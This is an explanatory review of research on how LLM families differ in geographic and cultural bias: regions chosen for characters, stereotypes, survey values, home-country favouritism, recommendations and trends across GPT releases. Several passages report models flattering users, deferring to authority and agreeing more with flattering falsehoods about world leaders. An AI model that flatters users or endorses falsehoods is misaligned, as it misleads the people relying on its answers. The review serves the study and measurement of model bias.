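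The task probably explains most of the contrast. A question about festivals or crafts prompts an example from a country famous for them, while a story about someone fixing a computer needs an ordinary person in an ordinary place. Some of the situations, such as applying for food stamps, also suggest the United States. Le Jeune and colleagues think the Latin American share may come from training that increases the representation of Americans with Latin American roots.

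A region can appear often and still be portrayed unfavourably. In the English stories, 46 per cent of the characters identified as Christian come from Latin America, and 78 per cent have a low income. Models writing in English also tended to make Latin American immigrants less educated. If representation were measured only by how often each region appears, these characters would be counted as good representation for Latin America.

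The effect of the language does carry over from the 24-language study. In Hindi stories, 84 per cent of characters come from South Asia, and in Ukrainian stories 78 per cent come from Europe. In Spanish stories, 67 per cent come from Latin America and 9 per cent from Europe.

The figures on origin combine all 23 models, so we can't tell from them whether Claude's characters come from different places than Qwen's. Le Jeune and colleagues compare developers only on harmful stereotypes. They count two traits as associated if the second is at least twice as common among characters with the first as among characters in general, and if the link passes a statistical test. They count an association as harmful if a panel of British participants gave it a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. For example, ten of the models produced a link between high income and being Jewish.

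Google's models produced between 35 and 45 harmful associations each, and Alibaba's between 33 and 44. The ranges were 22 to 33 for OpenAI, 27 to 28 for Mistral and 21 to 38 for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only Anthropic model with a count in Google's range. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, because no developer had more than six models and five developers had only one. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which again suggests that much of the pattern is common to the industry.

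### Values and advice

The overlap between developers is at least as clear in surveys of values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions from two international surveys to ten models in 11 languages. Two of the models came from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, and one each from Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Four styles of prompt, each run 12 times, produced 332,640 replies in total.

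They then correlated the models' answers with those of people in 11 countries, using 23 questions on which answers varied enough. A correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly across the questions and 0 if they are unrelated. When the prompt asked for the answer of "a human" in each language, without naming a nationality, the average correlation was 0.75 with Germany, 0.73 with the United States, 0.71 with the Netherlands and 0.68 with Japan. Brazil came next at 0.35, and India was last at 0.10.

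Changing the prompt language made little difference. When the prompt was in Chinese, the correlation was 0.38 with Chinese respondents, 0.81 with Germans and 0.80 with Japanese. All ten models, including the two from China, showed similar patterns.

People in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan give similar answers to these questions, so a model that resembles Germans will tend to resemble the other three as well. Japan's place in this group therefore doesn't show that the models reflect anything specific to Japan. Luther and Brown also found that models struggled to match Japanese answers, which is another reason for caution.

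The study does rank the models on a different skill, matching how people's answers vary from country to country. GPT-4o came first, followed by the two Claude models, while GPT-3.5, Qwen and GPT-4 were at the bottom. So the GPT family has both the best model and two of the three worst. Gemini's position depends on the prompt. On the World Values Survey questions, it had the lowest correlation (0.04) when only the language changed, but an average one (0.43) when an English prompt named a nationality.

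GPT-3.5 picked a region most readily in the forced-choice test but gave the fewest usable answers to the value questions, at 76 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-4o and 94 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is the reverse of the forced-choice order, although the exact model versions may differ between the tests. Some of the unusable replies were claims that the model had no personal values. How readily a model commits to an answer seems to depend heavily on the subject of the question, so neither test is a good basis for calling one family cautious.

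Models' practical advice may not match their survey answers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) therefore gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. The prompts covered ten countries. Some stated the user's country, and others changed only the language. Two judge models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (putting family, community or authority first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from the ratings a score based on how people in that country had answered a related survey question.

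On average, the advice was more individualist than the surveys would predict, by 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference between GPT and Claude is negligible, at 0.017 standard deviations (Cohen's d), while Gemini differs from each of them by about 0.32.

The survey benchmark is debatable, because an opinion about divorce is not the same as advice on an arranged marriage. This matters less for comparing the models, since the benchmark is the same for all three and cancels out of the difference in averages. The judges are a bigger concern, because they often disagreed about how individualist a reply was (their ratings had a correlation of only 0.575).

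Gemini's lower average also does not make it the most accurate model. Japan is the one country where all three models were less individualist than the survey predicted, and Gemini was the furthest off there, by 0.79 points against 0.33 for Claude and 0.18 for GPT. Excluding Japan hardly changes the gap between the models, with averages of about 1.05 for GPT, 1.03 for Claude and 0.61 for Gemini. Gemini's advice puts less weight on the individual, which brings it closer to survey answers in some countries but further from them in Japan.

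The size of the gap also depends on the language. When prompts in both languages stated the user's country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. The gap between them is therefore about 0.28 points smaller in local languages than in English. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Gemini's broader multilingual training explains its lower average, but did not test this. Another possible explanation is that Gemini Flash is a lower-tier model.

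### Does any order survive?

The table compares the main results by developer. A lower number means less of what the test measures, and a range covers several models.

| Developer | Commits to a region (0 to 10) | Skew in DiSCo | Harmful stereotypes in StereoTales | Individualist lean in advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.5–3.2 | 0.151 | 21–38 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 5.8–9.5 | 0.145 | 22–33 | 0.92 |
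| Google | 3.1–6.9 | 0.124 | 35–45 | 0.46 |
| Meta | 7.8 | 0.189 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 0.197 | 27 | not tested |
| Alibaba | not tested | 0.144 | 33–44 | not tested |
| Mistral | 2.6 | not tested | 27–28 | not tested |

These tests don't rank the families in the same order. Google has the lowest figures for skew and individualist advice, but the highest for stereotypes. In DiSCo, DeepSeek's picks are the most skewed and Alibaba's are among the most even, yet DeepSeek has fewer stereotypes than any Alibaba model. Anthropic and OpenAI differ clearly only in how often their models commit to a region, which is the measure least connected to which countries a model represents.

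A model family could consistently avoid stereotypes and still choose British breakfasts. But a general claim that one family is "less geographically biased" than another would need some agreement between measures, and the measures used so far agree very little.

These tests neither confirm nor contradict the 24-language study's most striking difference, which is that Qwen strongly prefers Japan to the United States while Command-R has the opposite preference. None of them includes a Command-R model or reports how often each family picks or mentions Japan. Sorting the StereoTales characters by developer would be the quickest partial check, since Le Jeune and colleagues have released the stories and the recorded traits. It would show whether Alibaba's models invent more East Asian characters than OpenAI's do, but it could not separate Japan from China.

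## Do models favour the country where they were built?

If developers shape which countries a model represents, American models should favour the United States and Chinese models should favour China. Each developer chooses its own training text, hires the people who rate answers, and must follow its own country's laws. But developers everywhere train on many of the same English web pages, so a Chinese model could easily pick up an American bias.

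*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute from relative bias. A model has an absolute bias towards China if it rates China above other countries, and a relative bias if it rates China higher than other developers' models do. Only relative bias is evidence that the developer matters. Most models lean towards the US on many tests, so the same lean in an American model is weak evidence that it favours its home country. Chinese models are a better test, because they should differ from the rest if models favour the country where they were built.

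### Recommending brands and places

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on requests for recommendations. Their method, ChoiceEval, starts from nine user profiles, such as people on a budget or people who want the newest technology. GPT-4o adapted each profile to each of ten topics, from laptops to universities, and each time wrote 23 questions that such a user might ask, for a total of 2,070. A typical question is "Which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights?"

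The researchers asked every question in English, in a new chat each time, from Sweden in March 2025. GPT-4o then processed each answer five times, extracting up to five recommendations each time. The five names extracted most often became the answer's top five. A person merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France", and a manual check of 15 questions per topic found no errors.

For eight topics, the researchers sorted the recommendations by region, using a company's headquarters or a city's location. They then compared the regions within each user profile:

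LOR = ln((n_US + 0.5) / (n_Asia + 0.5))

Here n is the number of top-five places that went to each region, and the 0.5 avoids dividing by zero. If people on a budget got 60 American hotel recommendations and 12 Asian ones, the result would be ln(60.5/12.5), or about 1.6. Zero means equal numbers, and a positive value means more American recommendations. Rienecker and colleagues call this a log odds ratio, although it compares two counts rather than two odds. They averaged it over the nine profiles, and the table converts those averages back into American recommendations per Asian one.

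| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 143 | 42 | 140 |
| Telecommunications | 140 | 36 | 23 |
| Weekend cities | 15 | 47 | 1.4 |
| Hotel chains | 11 | 13 | 6.4 |
| Running shoes | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Electric cars | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Laptops | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Smartphones | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The largest ratios are not precise. The formula gives 143 for 71 American universities and no Asian ones, so that value mainly means that Asian universities were almost entirely absent.

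DeepSeek recommended significantly more American than Asian names in six of the eight topics, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Rienecker and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek is still more balanced than the two American models. In the comparison with Asia, that conclusion depends heavily on one topic, weekend cities. Without it, the average log ratio is 1.91 for DeepSeek, 1.90 for Gemini and 2.22 for GPT. In the comparison with Europe, also without weekend cities, DeepSeek leans towards the US somewhat less than the other two models, with an average of 1.80 against 2.35 for Gemini and 2.16 for GPT.

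For weekends away, DeepSeek included Paris in 51 per cent of its answers, while GPT most often suggested Portland and Gemini most often suggested Asheville, North Carolina. Both American cities are too far from Sweden for a weekend trip. For travel destinations generally, all three models recommended the US more often than any other country. It was among the top five in 49 per cent of GPT's answers, 33 per cent of Gemini's and 32 per cent of DeepSeek's. In the 24-language study, a newer DeepSeek model named Japan twice as often as the US, so the country that comes first depends on the kind of request. The American models also differed on wine. GPT recommended American wine most often, while Gemini and DeepSeek most often recommended French wine.

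The regional figures can't show whether DeepSeek favours Chinese brands, because "Asia" also includes Japan and South Korea. All three models recommended Samsung, a South Korean company, more than any other phone maker, and DeepSeek included it in every answer. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, so they may be worded as if the customer were American. That could inflate the American lead in all three models, but it affects comparisons between them less, since they received the same questions.

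### The developer or the language?

ChoiceEval used only English, and questions in English may lead any model to give American answers. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) varied the language as well as the developer. They wrote 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Mandarin Chinese. None named a country.

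Four of the models came from American developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat). Each model answered under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules each one assumed. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83 per cent.

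Averaged over the three conditions, foreign models assumed a country's framework at almost the same rate as models built there. The American models assumed the US framework in 43 per cent of their English answers and under 1 per cent of their Chinese ones, while the Chinese models assumed China's framework in 3 per cent of their English answers and 51 per cent of their Chinese ones. These figures alone therefore don't show that each model defaults to its home country when the language allows it.

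| Framework assumed | Language of the prompt | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 43% | 39% |
| United States | Chinese | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| China | English | 0.4% | 3% |
| China | Chinese | 49% | 51% |

Changing the language moves these shares by 36 to 48 percentage points, while changing the developer's country moves them by at most about 4. Most of the remaining answers compared several countries or were general.

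The averages hide some larger differences between developers. With no added instruction, the American models assumed US rules more often in English than the Chinese models did (29 per cent of answers against 16), and the Chinese models assumed China's rules more often in Chinese (62 per cent against 43). Both gaps fit the hypothesis that models favour their home country, but both reversed when the models had to give a single answer. The Chinese models then assumed US rules more often in English (81 per cent against 70), and the American models assumed China's rules more often in Chinese (59 per cent against 46). A stable preference for the home country would probably not reverse. The two Qwen versions also differ more from each other than the two groups of models do. Qwen3-8B assumed China's rules in 38 per cent of its Chinese answers, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 68 per cent.

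In the 24-language study, how often models referred to the country where they were built also depended strongly on the language of the question. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese would therefore gain little by switching from a Chinese chatbot to an American one, and would do better to mention Germany in the question.

A model's developer may modestly affect which languages the model favours. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) examined which language a model favours when information in two languages conflicts. Eastern and Western models both tended to favour Chinese, but the tendency was stronger in the Eastern models, which also leaned slightly against English.

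### Taking sides between countries

The best evidence for a home-country effect comes from a test in which models judge which country was right in a dispute. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote 79 scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and filled them in with 28 pairs of countries. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which models usually gave opposite answers to the two questions, as they should if they have a real preference.

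The study tested the base and chat versions of seven small open models from seven developers. Scores are in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. In English, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from −0.15 as a base model to +2.91 (odds of about 18 to 1) as a chat model.

None of the other three Chinese chat models clearly favoured China. Baichuan 2 scored +0.17, GLM 4 −0.10 and Yi 1.5 −0.72. Six of the seven families, all except Yi, moved towards the developer's side after tuning. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence.

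For the Western models, moving towards "the developer's side" meant moving against China, which isn't the same as favouring their own country. Llama and Gemma, both American, were least biased against China when the other country was the US. Mistral, from France, disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only in French (+0.45). The Mistral result is uncertain because in English the model gave only 9 per cent of its probability to the two permitted answers.

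Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland". Its preference for China mostly disappeared when it had to explain its reasoning before choosing. Its final choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country, and the underlying score fell from +2.91 to +0.84. The forced-choice result therefore probably overstates the bias a user would see in a written answer.

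A larger version, Qwen2.5 72B, did not side with China in disputes over history. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 events involving the US, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they gave four models a statement from each side and let them choose one, call both correct or call both wrong. In disputes between the US and China, Qwen chose the American view 31 per cent of the time and the Chinese view 21 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick's results were nearly the same, at 29 and 24 per cent, whereas GPT-4o mini chose the American view 81 per cent of the time. The US–China results rest on 14 events with three runs each, so each answer accounts for about 2.4 percentage points.

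The fourth model, GigaChat-Max, is Russian, but it chose the American view in 64 per cent of disputes between the US and the Soviet Union. Perhaps the American statements were more accurate or better written, since language models helped to draft some of them. That could explain a general preference for the American view, but not why two American models differed so much while an American and a Chinese one gave almost the same results.

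A model can rate its own country's leader higher than other models do without rating that leader highest. In March 2025, Chang and colleagues had four models rate countries and six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They collected 5,000 responses from GPT-4o, 1,200 from DeepSeek, 3,000 from Grok and 10,000 from Mistral. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. It also rated China higher than the Western models did, but rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. The large samples make the averages stable, but they come from repeating a small set of questions, so they are weak evidence about other subjects.

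Chang and colleagues also tested whether favouring a leader makes a model more likely to accept misinformation. They assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek a level of favour towards each leader, with 500 samples per level, and measured agreement with false statements. When the assigned favour was higher, both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. Favour had much less effect on GPT-4o's response to attacks, and DeepSeek's rejection of attacks on Xi and Macron hardly changed. Because the researchers set the level of favour themselves, the test shows what a home bias could lead to but doesn't measure how common such a bias is.

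The developer's country appears to matter more on subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. For fifteen, the position changed with the language. Problems such as outright refusals and repetition of the Communist Party's position were most severe in Chinese-made models. Bladon and Bent deliberately left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so their test probably misses some of the strongest home-country effects. However, a model's replies about Taiwan are a poor guide to its replies on everyday subjects such as breakfast, because a developer can restrict a few political subjects without changing anything else.

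The largest balanced comparison found no effect of the developer's country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it away from someone, such as a rival at work. It varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected, and measured how often the models refused. Both groups were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, although the researchers had expected any bias to follow the developer's country. The differences were small, and swapping the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by no more than 1.7 percentage points. With 24 models, the comparison would probably have detected a strong effect of the developer's country but could have missed a weak one. Refusals are also only indirect evidence about which countries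 a model mentions.

In other tests, even Chinese models lean towards the US. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compared models' rankings of countries with a neutral baseline. In one set of seven comparisons, Qwen 3 placed the US above the baseline six times, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and a Mistral model did so all seven times. All four mostly ranked China below the baseline. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two values questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona reduced this tendency only slightly.

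### How often do Qwen models mention China?

None of these tests counts how often models mention countries in answers to open questions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted these mentions in English for the base and instruct versions of several open models. They conclude that tuning makes models more alike, whatever their origin, by making them all mention Japan and the US more often. Their counts support this for Japan, which every instruct model in the table below mentions more often than its base version. The counts for China and the US fit this conclusion less well.

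| Model | Developer's country | China, base | China, instruct | US, base | US, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 85 | 25 | 144 | 391 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | US | 116 | 35 | 194 | 333 |
| Gemma-2-9b | US | 80 | 18 | 317 | 217 |
| Gemma-2-27b | US | 71 | 23 | 202 | 285 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 73 | 34 | 146 | 580 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 32 | 310 | 385 | 304 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | China | 35 | 140 | 399 | 247 |
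| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 67 | 192 | 606 | 386 |

The Qwen base models mention China less often than any of the other base models, and the US more often. After tuning, they mention China three to ten times as often as before, and the US less often. Mentions of China fall by at least half after tuning in all five Western models. Qwen's instruct models mention China 140 to 310 times, compared with 18 to 35 times for Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and 19 to 52 times for four instruct models from the American OLMo family.

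In Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' table, average mentions of China rise from 70 to 97 after tuning, although they write that these mentions decline substantially. The average rises because the increase in Qwen outweighs the decline in the other five models. Tuning seems to make models more alike in how often they mention Japan, but it moves Qwen and the Western models in opposite directions on China.

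This bias is relative, since none of the three Qwen models mentions China more than any other country. The 7B version comes closest, with 321 mentions of Japan, 310 of China and 304 of the US. Bladon and Bent found that this same version was neutral before tuning and strongly favourable to China afterwards, so two very different tests show the same change in the same model. However, the three Qwen models probably share much of their tuning data, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. The table includes no models from other Chinese developers.

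The Western models show no comparable home effect. The instruct versions of Llama and Gemma mention the US 307 times on average, compared with 312 times for those of Qwen. Mistral mentions the US more than any other model in the table does, but mentions France only 18 times.

It is unclear whether newer Qwen models still have this tilt. In the 24-language study, China gets 11 per cent of Qwen3-Next's mentions of the twelve countries counted, excluding own-country references, against 10 per cent for Claude, 9 per cent for DeepSeek and 6 per cent for GPT. Those shares show no clear home effect, but they combine 23 languages and could hide one in English. In English, the eight models together mention China 367 times. If the seven models other than Qwen3-Next each did so about 27 times, the average for the Western instruct models in the table, Qwen3-Next would account for roughly 180 mentions,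 close to the figure for Qwen2.5-72B.

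## Does the skew shrink or grow from one release to the next?

The most direct evidence comes from two generations of one family, where the country mentioned most changed but mentions became no more even overall. OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-3-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released about a year apart, answered the same open questions. The older model named the United States far more than any other country, while the newer one named Japan most often. For other families, the evidence comes mostly from tests of values, stereotypes and knowledge, which also show no steady trend.

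### From OLMo-2 to OLMo-3

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked the finished versions of both models their 1,320 English questions. They report the counts in an appendix that compares stages of training, but do not discuss differences between generations.

| | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 163 | 478 |
| United States | 566 | 171 |
| India | 79 | 89 |
| France | 65 | 86 |
| Italy | 62 | 78 |
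| China | 34 | 19 |
| Brazil | 29 | 11 |
| Egypt | 18 | 5 |
| Places mentioned | 158 | 124 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The US came up on about 43 per cent of the questions with OLMo-2 and only 13 per cent with OLMo-3, while Japan rose from 12 to 36 per cent. Chance would typically change counts of this size by fewer than 20 mentions, so it cannot explain the swap. The base models moved towards the US instead, so the swap arose in later training.

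OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 have identical entropy scores, so they look equally concentrated, but OLMo-3 mentions 34 fewer places. If the researchers normalized each score by that model's own number of places, as their wording suggests, the scores correspond to about 25.5 equally common places for OLMo-2 and 22 for OLMo-3. That would make OLMo-3 slightly more concentrated.

The loss is among the less frequently mentioned places. Among the twelve countries with published counts, mentions became a little more even between OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, going from the equivalent of 5.5 equally common countries to 6.4. This is partly because Japan's lead in OLMo-3 is smaller than the American lead was in OLMo-2. OLMo-3 is therefore an improvement if the concern is American dominance, but not if it is how rarely countries such as Egypt or Brazil appear.

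That comparison covers only one pair of models in one language, but the same study allows a rougher check on three other families because it gives English diversity scores for older and newer versions. Llama's score fell from 174 places in both sizes of Llama-3.1 to 135 in Llama 4 Maverick, and Mistral's fell from 160 in Mistral-7B to 145 in Magistral Small. Qwen's rose from between 118 and 150 in three versions of Qwen2.5 to 152 in Qwen3-Next. These scores show that a newer release can mention fewer places, but the older and newer models also differ in size and design, so age may have little to do with the changes.

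There is also weak evidence that newer models in general mention the US less. The eight open instruct models from Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen all date from 2024, and in English they average 341 mentions of Japan and 343 of the US. The eight models in the 24-language comparison, five of them from 2025, average 362 mentions of Japan and 254 of the US. The US average is about a quarter lower in the second group, while Japan's is slightly higher. However, the two groups contain different developers, so the difference might come from including models such as Command-R or Claude rather than from release dates.

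### The missing test of GPT, Claude and Gemini

No published study appears to have tested successive releases of GPT, Claude or Gemini on the same open-ended questions. This is a large gap because these families are among the most widely used.

For GPT, the closest available evidence comes from Janowicz and colleagues, who asked models to name a country. The answer switched from Brazil to Japan between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which looks like a smaller version of the OLMo swap. But a single prompt that asks only for a country is a poor guide to what a model will say about weddings or public health.

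*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025) covers a better range of requests. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o prompts that name no country, such as a request for high-protein dishes, and scored how often the answers included foods, clothes, festivals or landmarks from each of 29 countries. It tested only one release per family, so its scores cannot show a trend. But the whole experiment cost less than $150, so repeating it on four or five generations of each family would cost very little by the standards of this research, provided that the developers still offer the old models.

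That condition matters because developers withdraw old models. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared five GPT models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, but they could use only one of their ten prompt wordings for GPT-3. OpenAI had discontinued the model before they began testing the other nine wordings.

### Values in successive GPT models

Tao and colleagues' series, which they later extended to 2024, is still useful as history. It runs from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and compares each model's values with survey data from 107 countries and territories.

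They used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a chart on which political scientists place countries by their average answers. One of the questions asks whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and protection of the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. Each model answered as "an average human being" or a similar phrase, and the researchers placed its average answers on the same map. The distance between model m and country c is then the ordinary straight-line distance:

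d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²)

Averaged over all the countries, the distance was almost the same for GPT-4o (2.42) as for GPT-3 (2.39), released four years earlier. In between, it rose to 3.35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then fell to 2.69 for GPT-4 and was 2.71 for GPT-4 Turbo.

All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the secular-traditional axis, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o more secular and GPT-4 Turbo more traditional, but Tao and colleagues saw no trend over time. The nearest country was Sweden for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Australia for GPT-4, the Netherlands for GPT-4 Turbo and Finland for GPT-4o, all in Protestant Europe or the English-speaking world. Jordan was the farthest country from each of these four models.

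Average distance is an awkward measure of fairness, though, because a model can lower it by moving to the middle of the map, where it would be moderately close to many countries without resembling any of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest average because it sits far out in the secular, self-expressive corner, and GPT-4's lower average reflects a move away from that corner more than a wider range of values.

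In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested later GPT models with a different survey, a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores a population on six scales, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They added up the gaps between a model's six scores and a country's, so a lower total means a closer match. In English, with no country named, GPT-4 was 191.75 points from the United States, GPT-4o was 86.5 and GPT-5 was 76.75.

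GPT moved towards the US up to GPT-4o, away from it with GPT-4.1, and back towards it with GPT-5. The three figures above show a steady move towards the US only because they omit GPT-4.1. Subtracting the other five models' distances from the published total for all six gives GPT-4.1 a distance of 155 points from the US.

The two surveys also give different results for GPT-4. Luther and Brown found it closer to China (127.75 points) than to the US, whereas its nearest neighbours on the cultural map were Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. Part of the difference could be noise, since Luther and Brown collected only 20 completed surveys per condition and set the output randomness very high. But the questionnaires also cover different topics, and a trend that depends on which questionnaire is used is a poor basis for claims about a model family.

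*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared two ways of improving a model. It examined size using Google's Gemma family, which ranges from 2 to 27 billion parameters. It examined successive commercial products using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which differ in later training as well as scale.

The researchers asked the models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report the replies, rather than to give their own opinions. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese and didn't name a country. For each topic, the researchers compared the share of imagined replies in favour with the share of real people in favour. They called a model US-centred if its replies matched Americans better than people in the countries where the language is native.

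Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not consistently more or less US-centred. The US bias shrank in later OpenAI models in Danish and in larger Gemma models in Dutch, but neither family changed significantly in English or Portuguese. Five of the six models were US-centred in Dutch and three in Danish, but none in Portuguese. The measurements were noisy enough that they could hide a modest trend. A model's replies to differently worded versions of the same question agreed with one another less than repeated samples of real people did, and even the best match with survey data was only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

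The American default may not hold at all in some newer models. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model's judgement on a subjective matter changed when the user added "I am from" and a country. If the model already assumed that country, the addition should change little. For Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B, the US caused the most changes of any country tested, and none of the models had the fewest changes for the US. The results for single countries have wide margins of error, so they only hint at a departure from what the older surveys found.

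### Stereotypes fell and then came back

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) tracked stereotypes across five generations of GPT in *When LLMs Imagine People*. They asked each model to brainstorm "20 diverse user profiles" at a time until they had 10,000 invented people per model. Each profile gave a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest.

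The researchers then measured how strongly each of the first four traits predicted each of the last four, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of profiles, k and r are the numbers of categories in the two traits, and χ² measures how far the combinations differ from what we would expect if the traits were unrelated. If a model gave every Latino character a job in healthcare and every Asian character a job in software, V would be 1 for those two groups. V would be 0 if both groups had the same mix of jobs, even if nine characters in ten were Asian, because it doesn't measure how often each group appears.

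Because V behaves differently when there are more categories, Cao and colleagues rescaled it so that values above 1 count as very high bias. The average across the 16 pairs of traits fell from 0.803 in GPT-3.5 to 0.707 in GPT-4 and 0.678 in GPT-4o, then rose to 0.838 in GPT-4.1 and 0.950 in GPT-5. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is not statistically significant, but the earlier fall and the later rise are.

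Ethnicity is the trait closest to country, and it follows the same pattern, with larger changes. The average across its four pairs is 0.91 for GPT-3.5, 0.77 for GPT-4, 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 1.06 for GPT-5. It improved with each release through GPT-4o, then worsened in the next two.

The table puts the GPT results side by side. Lower numbers mean a shorter distance or weaker stereotypes.

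| Model | Distance from 107 countries' values | Same, when the prompt names the country | Distance from US values | Stereotypes in invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.35 | 2.83 | not tested | 0.803 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 191.75 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 86.5 | 0.678 |
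| GPT-4.1 | not tested | not tested | about 155 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 76.75 | 0.950 |

The model's survey answers moved closer to Americans' answers from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Its stereotypes hardly changed between the first pair of releases but grew stronger between the second. These two measures move together less than they should if one underlying "cultural bias" rose and fell with each release.

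### Some faults do decline with new generations

Erratic model behavior does not fully explain the lack of a trend. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on faults such as flattering the user, deferring to authority and treating weak and strong evidence as equal. The models filled a blank in a short passage with one of five options, ranging from sound to clearly faulty.

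Newer major versions did better than earlier models on 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5 scored lower (better) than GPT-4.1 on seven of eight faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash on all eight, Claude Haiku 4.5 lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven of eight, and Grok 4 Fast lower than Grok 3 mini on four of six. Smaller updates had no such effect. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.1 Fast, the later model scored lower on 12 of 22 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

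Bosnjakovic calculates that at least 26 of the 30 comparisons would show improvement by chance about three times in 100,000. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they come from only four pairs of models, and several of the faults overlap. If each pair is counted once, all four improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The evidence that models improved from one generation to the next is good, but weaker than the published figure suggests.

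None of these faults concerns countries, so we can't assume the result holds for representation skew. For example, GPT-5 does better than GPT-4.1 on seven of Bosnjakovic's eight faults but has stronger stereotypes in the persona audit.

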